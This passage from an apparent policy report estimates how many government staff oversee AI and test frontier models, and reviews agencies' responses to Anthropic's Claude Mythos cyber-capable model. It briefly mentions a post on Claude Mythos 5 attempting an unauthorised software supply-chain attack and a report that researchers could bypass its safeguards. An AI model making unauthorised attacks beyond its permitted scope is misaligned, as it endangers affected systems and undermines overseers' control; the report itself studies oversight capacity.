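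Ruberry confirms that the task force has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the report sets out which agency does what, it could replace much of the guesswork about which bodies to include, but counting their capacity would still require staff numbers.

The task force has also been setting deadlines for companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord had no deadlines, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

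By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should help prevent models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

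None of this adds public staff, because the companies will employ the safety teams and pay the auditors, and the task force's known members already have government jobs. Clayton has too many other duties to meet the half-time threshold.

Coordination can still help existing staff get more done. Suppose ten agencies have five model testers each, and a fifth of their work repeats what another agency has already done. Ending the repetition would free 10 FTEs. If coordination took each tester half a day a week, it would use 5 FTEs, leaving a net gain of 5. If there were little duplication, the meetings would take more time than they saved. No published evidence shows how much duplication there is, so it is safest to add nothing to either total and describe the task force in a note.

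The task force could add capacity by getting agencies to hire. Kupor's office is well placed to do this, since NSPM-11 directed it to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government.

### Giving a range for secret staff

When an agency keeps its staff numbers secret, we can estimate a range from the work it has to do. Enough is public about the NSA's testing duties to make a rough estimate. Stein and colleagues assume that a demanding test for one threat could take up to a dozen auditors. A 30-day access period has about 21 working days, so 12 people testing one covered model for the whole period would use 252 working days, or about 1.15 FTEs. Six covered models a year would need about 7 FTEs, and 40 would need about 46.

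The agency also needs people to maintain the benchmark, write guidance and work with companies. Allowing 13 for that gives a low end of 20. For the high end, comparing the agency with a similar body is safer than adding up tasks, because a secret agency may have tasks that outsiders don't know about. The UK institute has just over 100 technical staff. A high end of 200, about twice that number, leaves room for the wider scrutiny of models that VandeHei describes.

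By the same reasoning, the Energy Department adds 10 to 80 people to the count if each of its ten laboratories in TRAINS has between one and eight people who mainly test other developers' models.

| Agency | Main AI work | AI overseers (FTEs) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Use, protection, testing | 20–200 | Workload and comparison |
| Pentagon's AI office | Use | 0–10 | Allowance |
| Energy Department laboratories | Use, testing | 10–80 | Ten laboratories in TRAINS |
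| CISA | Protection, some testing | 5–40 | Share of about 2,500 staff |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Chip exports | 25–120 | Share of 500–600 staff |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Protection | 5–40 | Allowance |
| Total | | 65–490 | |

The NSA accounts for more than two-fifths of the gap between 65 and 490. Without it the range would be 45 to 290, and a careful count will give both ranges so that readers can see how much depends on an agency nobody outside can check. The NSA's own range is 20 to 200. If a single figure is needed, the geometric mean, about 63, is better than the ordinary average of 110, which lies too close to the top when the ends differ by a factor of ten.

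An agency could narrow a range such as 20 to 200 people without revealing its exact numbers. Members of the congressional intelligence committees, who are allowed to see secret budgets, could ask the NSA to state publicly whether fewer than 50, between 50 and 150, or more than 150 people work mainly on testing other developers' models. A foreign spy would learn little from the answer, and even the widest band would be much narrower than the original range.

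## Estimating the catastrophic-risk share and adding up

Seventeen public bodies now have a staff range, but the narrow count also requires each body's catastrophic-risk share, which no agency publishes. An outsider can estimate the share from the unit a person works in, what a team does and produces, or the risks an agency's documents discuss. These methods can give very different answers for the same body.

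### Units

The quickest method gives everyone in a unit the same share, for example 100% in a weapons-testing team and 0% in a privacy office. It needs only an organisation chart and a staff list.

The method overstates the catastrophic-risk share in specialist units, because teams do more than their names suggest. In a job advert, AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) describes a Chem Bio team that includes virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and machine-learning researchers. The team studies chemical and biological misuse and the safeguards against it, but it also studies what AI can do in scientific research and development, some of which has little to do with weapons.

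Outside specialist units, by contrast, a count by unit understates work on catastrophic risk. A bank supervisor who prepares for AI-aided attacks gets a share of zero because of her unit's name. Reorganisations can also distort the count. If the three senior officials in the Reuters report moved from CAISSI to the White House and kept doing the same work, the count would show less work on catastrophic risk.

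### Tasks and outputs

A better estimate comes from what a team actually does. IFP's costing of a fully equipped US centre allows a rough version of this:

- developing tests and standards: $24.6 million
- monitoring AI progress and running tests: $13.7 million
- sharing findings and working with industry and other countries: $10.2 million
- bringing experts into government: $3.5 million

If all the testing, standards and monitoring concerned catastrophic risk, the share would be 74%. Monitoring also covers foreign adoption of AI and international competition, and counting only half of it lowers the share to 60%. These figures are for the centre IFP wants, so they are only a guide to how today's staff spend their time.

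CAISSI's published work suggests a similar figure. Three of five recent publications, or 60%, concern catastrophic risk, including its guide to measuring uplift.

Topic labels are a poor substitute for reading the outputs. The AI Security Institute filed two of its October 2026 posts under "Chem-Bio" and two under "Organisation". Counting by label would wrongly exclude an "Organisation" post on why Claude Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain, a topic close to the centre of work on loss of control. It would also wrongly include a "Chem-Bio" post on safeguards for protein models, which fall outside the narrow count.

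Counting outputs also gives a short blog post the same weight as a test that took months, and it misses whatever stays secret. The New York Times reports that the UK institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. CAISSI has stopped publishing its test results. Dangerous findings are the most likely to stay private, so this method probably understates the catastrophic-risk share at testing bodies. It may overstate the share at a regulator, since one report on frontier AI can attract more attention than a year of routine inspections.

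### What 684 federal documents discuss

Documents are easier to collect than staff lists. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT, analysed 684 US federal documents on AI from AGORA, an archive run by the research centre CSET. It included only documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

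A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each document a score for each of 24 risks:

1. The document does not mention the risk.
2. It mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and describes no specific measures.
3. It sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

The table shows the results for nine of the risks. "In detail" means a score of 3.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | In detail | Mentions as share of 684 |
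|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 73 | 49% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 39% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 38% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 37% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 27% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 18% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 6% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 1% |

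For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it in detail. The share is relatively high for cyberattacks and weapons, at 43%, compared with 22% for the security of AI systems.

The researchers coded 14 economic sectors in the same way and compared the results with a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk. National security appears in 415 documents and public administration in 392, but finance and insurance in only 93. The experts' median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks. The study calculates a gap by subtracting a sector's share of the documents on a risk from its rated vulnerability, and finance has the widest gap of any sector. The archive excludes banking law that applies to AI without naming it, so the gap does not prove that banks lack supervision.

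#### Problems with the coding

The 2026 study's appendix swaps the names of two subdomains but not their descriptions, which affects the most relevant row. It prints the description of cyberattacks and weapons under 4.2, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and the description of fraud under 4.3, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". In the original taxonomy, *The AI risk repository* (2024), 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. If the model scored documents by the names, 112 documents mention weapons and mass harm and 48 treat them in detail. If it scored them by the descriptions, the figures are 160 and 62. The main results list 112 and 48 under the weapons heading, so those are the better figures to use until the researchers clear this up.

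The coding has had little checking. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the wider mapping project, warns that the model tends to code a risk as covered wherever a text uses governance language. According to its project page, a systematic validation study is still under way.

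The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* tells readers to disregard its high count for the risk "governance failure" because the model did not interpret the term well enough. The rubric in Hung and colleagues' study addresses this problem by requiring a document to describe how governance might fail, but nobody has shown how well the model follows that instruction.

#### Why the counts cannot be added

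One document can mention many risks, and the counts for all 24 risk categories add up to 2,628, or nearly four per document. The categories also overlap because the definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes developing weapons and hacking. A bill about AI-designed pathogens could therefore appear under both "dangerous capabilities" and the weapons category.

The three categories closest to catastrophic risk are weapons and mass harm, dangerous capabilities, and AI pursuing its own goals. Their mentions add up to 273, which is the number of documents involved if none mentions more than one category. If the documents in the two smaller categories all fall within the largest, the number is 123. So between 18% and 40% of documents mention catastrophic risk, and between 7% and 14% treat it in detail.

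Adding the 332 documents on the security of AI systems would raise the upper limit to 88%. Most of those documents address a different problem, namely weaknesses that let an attacker steal data or corrupt a system's output, as when someone tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customer records.

#### Why documents are not staff

These percentages also can't be converted into staff numbers. The study gives a major executive order and a narrow provision equal weight, though either may assign work to hundreds of officials or to none. It includes proposed laws, which give officials no work unless they pass, and several of those that passed took more than a year, in one case 664 days. Many of the documents concern the government's own use of AI.

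The archive leaves out secret documents and most general laws, so it misses classified instructions to the NSA and the consumer law that the FTC applies to AI companies. The study also ends before the release of Claude Mythos and the executive order of June 2026 that gave the NSA its testing role. Its result is probably too low as an estimate of the staff share at security agencies today. It may be too high for regulators, because a single sentence about bioweapons counts as a mention.

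In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 AI governance instruments against 29 risks on a scale of 0 to 3, giving full marks only for provisions backed by enforcement. The average was 0.64, and Franklin found almost no enforcement mechanisms. This stricter scoring comes closer to measuring capacity, but an enforcement clause does not show whether anyone works on enforcement.

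Documents are most useful for finding bodies that a count has missed. Where tasks and outputs exist, they are the best evidence for the shares, and the other estimates have to rely on units.

### The tally

The table has one row for each body with a usable staff range. Cells with three numbers give low, middle and high values. The middle number of overseers is the geometric mean of the low and high values, except for the Pentagon's AI office, where the low value is zero and the middle value of 3 is an assumption.

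The shares are judgements. The UK institute's range of 60% to 90% comes from its research areas, and CAISSI's range is centred on the results for its tasks and outputs. The EU figure starts from the 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Regulators and the CAC get 0%, 1% and 5%. The NSA's range is wide because its staff test models' hacking skills but also help companies protect their technology.

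Evidence is "fair" if it starts from a staff or budget figure for the unit itself, and "weak" if it starts from a whole agency's size or an estimate of its workload. "Guess" means neither was available. No row has a grade above "fair" because none of these bodies publishes how many of its staff oversee AI.

| Body | AI overseers (FTEs) | Catastrophic-risk share (%) | Narrow count (FTEs) | Date | Evidence |
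|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | | |
| CAISSI | 19 / 23 / 29 | 50 / 65 / 85 | 10 / 15 / 25 | 2026 | Fair |
| NSA | 20 / 63 / 200 | 30 / 60 / 90 | 6 / 38 / 180 | 2026 | Weak |
| Energy Department laboratories | 10 / 28 / 80 | 60 / 80 / 90 | 6 / 22 / 72 | 2024 | Guess |
| CISA | 5 / 14 / 40 | 10 / 30 / 60 | 1 / 4 / 24 | 2025 | Weak |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 25 / 55 / 120 | 0 / 10 / 50 | 0 / 6 / 60 | 2024 | Weak |
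| Pentagon's AI office | 0 / 3 / 10 | 0 / 20 / 50 | 0 / 1 / 5 | – | Guess |
| FDA device centre | 18 / 40 / 88 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 4 | 2025 | Weak |
| NHTSA | 4 / 10 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 2025 | Weak |
| FTC | 10 / 17 / 30 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 2 | – | Guess |
| **United Kingdom** | | | | | |
| AI Security Institute | 215 / 234 / 255 | 60 / 75 / 90 | 129 / 176 / 230 | 2025–26 | Fair |
| National Cyber Security Centre | 5 / 14 / 40 | 10 / 30 / 60 | 1 / 4 / 24 | – | Guess |
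| Ofcom | 30 / 42 / 60 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 2025 | Fair |
| CMA | 10 / 20 / 40 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 2 | – | Guess |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 10 / 18 / 31 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 2026 | Weak |
| MHRA | 3 / 7 / 15 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 2024 | Fair |
| **European Union** | | | | | |
| EU AI Office | 60 | 40 / 60 / 75 | 24 / 36 / 45 | 2026 | Fair |
| **China** | | | | | |
| CAC | 45 / 110 / 270 | 0 / 1 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 14 | 2020, 2026 | Weak |

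The totals below use unrounded figures, so they can differ slightly from the sum of the rows.

| | Broad count (FTEs) | Narrow count (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 111 / 253 / 622 | 22 / 86 / 373 |
| United Kingdom | 273 / 335 / 441 | 130 / 181 / 261 |
| European Union | 60 | 24 / 36 / 45 |
| China | 45 / 110 / 270 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| Total | 489 / 758 / 1,393 | 176 / 304 / 692 |

In the middle case, Britain accounts for about 60% of the narrow count, nearly all of it from one institute. The US estimate ranges from a sixth of Britain's number to well over Britain's highest estimate. The EU's 60 has no range only because it assumes the AI Office's other staff are split evenly between units, an assumption that could easily be off by 10 or 20 people.

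The narrow total would reach 176 or 692 only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel out. A common shortcut is to square each body's distance from its middle value, add the squares and take the square root. That gives about 240 to 480 for the narrow count and 660 to 1,000 for the broad count. The real uncertainty is larger, because someone who defines catastrophic risk generously will raise several shares at once.

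In July, Transformer put the UK institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which seems to contradict the table, where the institute has ten times as many overseers. If the comparison counts only the institute's 100 or so technical staff, the US centre would have about 30 people, close to what its budget could fund while it still had its temporary loan. If it counts all 250 of the institute's staff, the centre could have about 80. The smaller number is more likely, because $15 million divided among 80 people is $187,500 each, less than the salary alone in IFP's costing.

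The British row could soon become the most outdated because of new funding. In October the UK government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%. If staff grew in proportion, it would gain about 140 overseers, more than the combined middle estimate for all the American bodies in the narrow count. The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, but the lab will itself use AI, so most of its staff may be users rather than overseers. The US centre's appropriation was $10 million in 2026 and in each of the previous two years, FedScoop reported.

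### Filling the gaps

Several bodies are missing from the table because no figure supports a row for them. The next table shows what plausible numbers would do.

| Missing body | Assumption | Broad count (FTEs) | Narrow count (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | A quarter to all of its AI budget pays for overseers; share 0 / 3 / 10% | 25 / 57 / 128 | 0 / 2 / 13 |
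| Five US and UK financial regulators | 5 to 50 overseers each; share 5 / 15 / 40% | 25 / 79 / 250 | 1 / 12 / 100 |
| National authorities under the EU AI Act | 5 to 30 per member state; share 0 / 1 / 5% | 135 / 331 / 810 | 0 / 3 / 41 |
| Chinese laboratories and institutes outside the CAC | 20 to 200 testers of other developers' models; share 20 / 40 / 70% | 20 / 63 / 200 | 4 / 25 / 140 |
| Total | | 205 / 530 / 1,388 | 5 / 42 / 293 |

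These additions raise the middle broad count from 758 to about 1,290 (70%) and the middle narrow count from 304 to about 346 (14%). The share of overseers' time spent on catastrophic risk falls from 40% to 27%. The 40% therefore reflects which bodies have usable numbers more than how governments divide their time. Bodies that work on frontier AI are easier to find, and anyone doing a count looks for them first.

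The Chinese institutes are the most important gap in the narrow count, followed by financial regulators. On these assumptions, including the institutes would raise China's middle total from 1 to 26 and its highest from 14 to about 150. The low Chinese figure in the main tally therefore describes the CAC, not the whole country.

Even a complete table for these four jurisdictions would not be a world total. The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with institutes similar to Britain's. Both totals also leave out the part-time experts who test models at weapons laboratories.

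### Which assumptions matter most

The test below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. It starts from a narrow count of 304 and a broad count of 758, both of which exclude the missing bodies.

| Assumption changed | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security work: leave it out, or count all of it | 224–349 | 758 |
| NSA overseers: 20 or 200 | 278–386 | 715–895 |
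| UK institute's share: 60% or 90% | 269–339 | 758 |
| Energy Department overseers: 10 or 80 | 289–345 | 740–810 |
| Export control share: 0% or 50% | 298–326 | 758 |
| CAC reviewers: 45 or 270 | 303–305 | 693–918 |
| EU national authorities: add 135 or 810 | 305–312 | 893–1,568 |

The narrow count depends most on the treatment of cyber security. The lower figure includes none of the AI oversight at the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Security Centre, and leaves out a seventh of the UK institute's staff because cyber misuse is one of the institute's seven named research areas. The higher figure includes all AI oversight at the three agencies.

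Both extremes are hard to defend. The narrow count should include someone who tests whether a frontier model could shut down a country's hospitals, but not someone who writes advice on stopping a chatbot from leaking customers' addresses. Many officials do both kinds of work, and a better staff list would not settle how to divide their hours. Whoever does the count has to decide how much damage an attack must do to count as catastrophic, and publish that threshold with the total.

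Secret staff affect the count almost as much. Leaving out the NSA would lower the middle narrow count to 266, and using the high end of the agency's range would raise it to 386. The uncertainty about the UK institute's share is smaller, and a published breakdown of its staff would remove most of it.

The Chinese reviewers barely affect the narrow count at either end of their range, but they can change the broad count by more than 200. The EU's national authorities have an even larger effect on the broad count, which they could double, but they would add at most eight FTEs to the narrow one. Anyone who wants a better narrow count can therefore ignore both groups and ask a few security and testing agencies how their staff divide their time.

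## Checking the count against the response to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from public release because of its skill at cyberattacks. It could find and exploit software weaknesses with little human help, and in tests it did work that takes human professionals days. Governments had to respond within weeks, mostly with staff they already had, so the episode tests whether people at agencies set up for other purposes can act on a frontier risk.

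| Date (2026) | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Access |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model; the Treasury and Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs | Warning |
| By 14 April | CAISI is testing the model | Testing |
| 21 April | CISA still has no access; the NSA does | Access |
| 5 May | CAISI announces three new testing agreements, then deletes the notice | Testing |
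| 15 May | UK financial authorities advise firms | Advice |
| About 1 June | Anthropic offers access to ENISA, the EU's cyber agency | Access |
| 2 June | An executive order gives the NSA, Treasury and CISA testing roles | Testing |
| First half of June | CISA gets full access | Access |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts two successor models | Compulsion |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | Compulsion |
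| 2 August | The EU AI Office's enforcement powers begin | Compulsion |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that ENISA has access to Mythos 5 | Access |

### Warnings and access

Anthropic warned some agencies itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), a company official said Anthropic had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and others. The official would not say whether Anthropic had briefed the Pentagon, with which it was in dispute.

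Banks heard from the government on the day of the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risks and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Bessent and Powell could give this warning without testing the model, but they needed bank chiefs to come when called, and a model tester at CAISI would have struggled to arrange that.

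The White House also hastily set up an interagency task force in the days after the release, according to IFP. Interagency groups like this one and the Super Intelligence Force, which followed in October, borrow officials from existing agencies, so they add nobody to either total.

Access to the model was much less even. Anthropic had given it to more than 40 companies and organisations through Project Glasswing, its early-access programme. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA was not among them, although the NSA was using the model. CAISI was testing the model's hacking skills, according to a Politico report relayed in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). The NSA and CAISI were working with Anthropic even though the president had told every agency to stop using its technology, an order reported in February in O'Brien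 and Toropin's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026).

Officials spent the spring trying to undo the effects of that order. By 16 April the White House was discussing federal use of the model with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House opposed the company's plan to let more organisations use the model, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

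CISA got full access about two months after the announcement. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) added that the White House had still not told the agency how to use the model. CISA had already shrunk, and its acting director had told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". But Axios could not determine whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get access, so the delay is weak evidence that CISA had too few people.

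Europe waited longer for access. In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after talks in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA would be the first EU agency with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

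Anthropic made its offer almost eight weeks after the announcement. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides then had to agree on secure arrangements. On 10 September a Commission spokesperson said that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a successor model, according to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the wait at three months.

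### Testing and advice

CAISI had the model early and knew how to test it, but the White House limited what it could do with the results. On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. A few days later it deleted the notice at the White House's request, according to Gold's August CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Officials also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings.

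Meanwhile, CAISI's work was being used as an argument against giving anyone new duties. President Trump withdrew a first version of the executive order in May, hours before he was due to sign it. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had pointed out that developers were already working with the government, including through CAISI's tests. The order Trump signed on 2 June did not mention CAISI, as *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (Axios, 2026) noted. CAISI's staff could do much less for other agencies while they had to stay out of the meetings, but a headcount would not show this reduction.

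In Britain, the AI Security Institute published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute found that the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for help.

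Financial authorities turned this kind of advice into instructions for their own industry. In a joint statement on 15 May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury told firms to make sure boards understood the risk, to fix software flaws faster and to check their suppliers. The statement set no new expectations, because existing rules already required firms to withstand and recover from disruption. A few officials who understood the new threat could therefore use rules and contacts that their colleagues had built over years.

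The Bank's governor also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries. The company agreed, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). Ofcom helped advise telecoms companies, and California's emergency services office (Cal OES) issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Neither total includes state officials such as the Cal OES staff who wrote the bulletin.

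The US government later created a more permanent channel for warnings, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the clearinghouse was already receiving information about vulnerabilities and prioritizing repairs.

### Who could compel a developer

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, took the strongest legal action, but it used the powers of the export control bureau. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards.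 Anthropic said it could not screen out foreign users at short notice, and it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

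Officials who normally deal with chips helped to stop and then restart a frontier model within 18 days. If 20 of them had worked on nothing else for those roughly 13 working days, their work would have amounted to about 1.2 FTEs over the year. Work like this adds little to an annual count, even when it is important.

It is harder to say whether the action was sound. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters but had never issued one this broad. Mayer Brown cites three of the bureau's own opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer sued to overturn the order. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic considered the reported weakness minor and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially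 halt new releases. The government was able to take two models offline, but it never published its technical reasons for doing so.

The administration could also influence a model's release by asking the developer. Fortune reported that, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

The EU AI Office was in a weaker position until August 2026 because it could not yet enforce the legal duties that developers of the most advanced models had been under since August 2025. Its 40 or so safety staff had to rely on cooperation when Mythos appeared. The European Commission says that the Office received information from these developers and held technical discussions about reducing risks. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's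 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Developers can also stop cooperating. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had allowed tests of Mythos 5. The institute kept its staff and skills but lost the chance for its findings to change the model's safeguards before launch.

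### What made staff useful

The table compares the bodies on five things that affected what their staff could do between April and June. A dash means the public evidence does not settle the point. The entries on clearances are based on whether each body does classified work.

| Body | Access to Mythos Preview | Technical skill | Security clearances | Industry contacts | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
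| CAISI | By mid-April | Model testing | Some staff | AI developers | None |
| NSA | By 21 April | Hacking and defence | Yes | Defence contractors | Informal, reported |
| CISA | June | Network defence | Some staff | All critical sectors | Over civilian agencies |
| US Treasury | Negotiating in April | – | Some staff | Banks | None over developers |
| Federal Reserve | – | – | – | Banks | Over banks |
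| Export control bureau | – | – | – | Exporters | Export licences |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Model testing | – | AI developers | None |
| NCSC | – | Network defence | Yes | Companies and public bodies | None |
| Bank of England and FCA | – | – | – | Financial firms | Over financial firms |
| ENISA | Offered, not yet in place | Network defence | – | – | None |
| EU AI Office | None by early June | Mostly technical safety unit | – | AI developers | From August |

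No body clearly had all five until CISA got access to Mythos in June, and CISA's legal power covered civilian agencies rather than developers. Britain made up for such gaps best, because its testers published their findings and other authorities passed advice to the firms they supervised. In the United States, CISA had the contacts to do something similar for power companies and hospitals, but it had to wait two months for access to the model.

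Security clearances mattered less in April than later, because Bessent and Powell could warn bankers about a commercial product without sharing secrets. The June order made hacking tests classified, which shut out testers without a clearance.

Staff also needed permission to act. The Office of the National Cyber Director exists to coordinate work like this, but Frazier explains that it has few powers of its own and depends on its director's standing with the president. More testers would not have settled the reported dispute between Bessent and the director, Sean Cairncross. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

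#### How the tally compares

At least eight of the seventeen bodies in the main tally took part in the response: CAISI, the NSA, CISA, the export control bureau, the UK institute, the NCSC, Ofcom and the EU AI Office. They account for about two-thirds of the broad count and 92% of the narrow count on the middle estimates. The narrow count therefore picked out most of the right bodies, but the test is partly circular. For example, the NSA's catastrophic-risk share is high because of testing duties it received after Mythos.

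The tally missed some of the most active offices, including the Treasury and the cyber director's office. Frazier puts the cyber director's staff at 85 full-time employees. If between a tenth and a quarter of them worked mainly on overseeing AI, the office would add 9 to 21 FTEs to the broad count.

Gold reported that CAISI had roughly 30 staff, close to the budget method's estimate of 33 for $15 million a year. The EU figure exists because of the episode. According to Pisonero Hernández, the question that produced the AI Office's totals of 140 and 40 followed the news about Mythos.

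### Whether staff can move in time

Agencies that lack the right people in an emergency can borrow them from elsewhere in government or bring in outsiders. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the 2025 Institute for Law & AI study that proposed a reserve of cleared experts, examines three ways for US agencies to bring in outsiders.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow someone from a university, a non-profit or a federally funded research centre. The lender may keep paying the salary, so the expert can cost the government nothing. But companies can't lend staff this way, which excludes most people at frontier developers. An assignment typically takes three to six months to arrange. The lender can end it at any time, and might do so in a crisis because it needs the same expert.

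An agency can also appoint an expert or consultant from anywhere, including a company. The person can waive government pay and keep an outside salary. Regulations bar agencies from giving these appointees the work of regular employees or using them to fill staff shortages. Those limits would be awkward for CAISI, which would mainly need more people to test frontier models, the work its regular employees already do.

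Schedule A, the remaining route, is a set of exceptions to normal competitive hiring. Hiring this way usually takes weeks or months and puts fewer limits on the work, but the government has to pay the whole salary. Under the exception for a "critical hiring need", an appointment lasts 30 days, and the agency can extend it once for another 30. The federal personnel office can create new exceptions without asking Congress.

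The Mythos episode shows how slow these routes are. If an agency had begun a three-to-six-month hire on 7 April, the expert would have arrived between early July and early October, after the Commerce Department had imposed and lifted its controls. Someone who started a critical-need appointment on 28 April, after only three weeks of paperwork, would have had to leave by 27 June, three days before the controls ended.

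Security clearances take even longer. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months and the highest levels take six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get them. The June order gave agencies until 1 August to develop the classified benchmark, so an outsider without a clearance had little chance of getting one in time to help. Many company researchers also own shares or options that could create a conflict of interest, and few would sell them to work briefly in government.

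Redeployable staff avoid most of these obstacles because they are already on the payroll, and some are already cleared. But their usefulness also depends on access to the model. Suppose a CISA analyst could learn to test Mythos in three weeks but had to wait two months for access before starting. She would not be ready for almost three months. A count of redeployable staff should include that wait in the stated time.

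The study concentrates on outsiders, so it doesn't show how many officials could move between agencies. Its first recommendation is that each agency should list its own AI security experts, with their clearances and other specialisms, which would help fill that gap. Besides the reserve, it recommends keeping some contractors on retainer.

### Why another emergency could go differently

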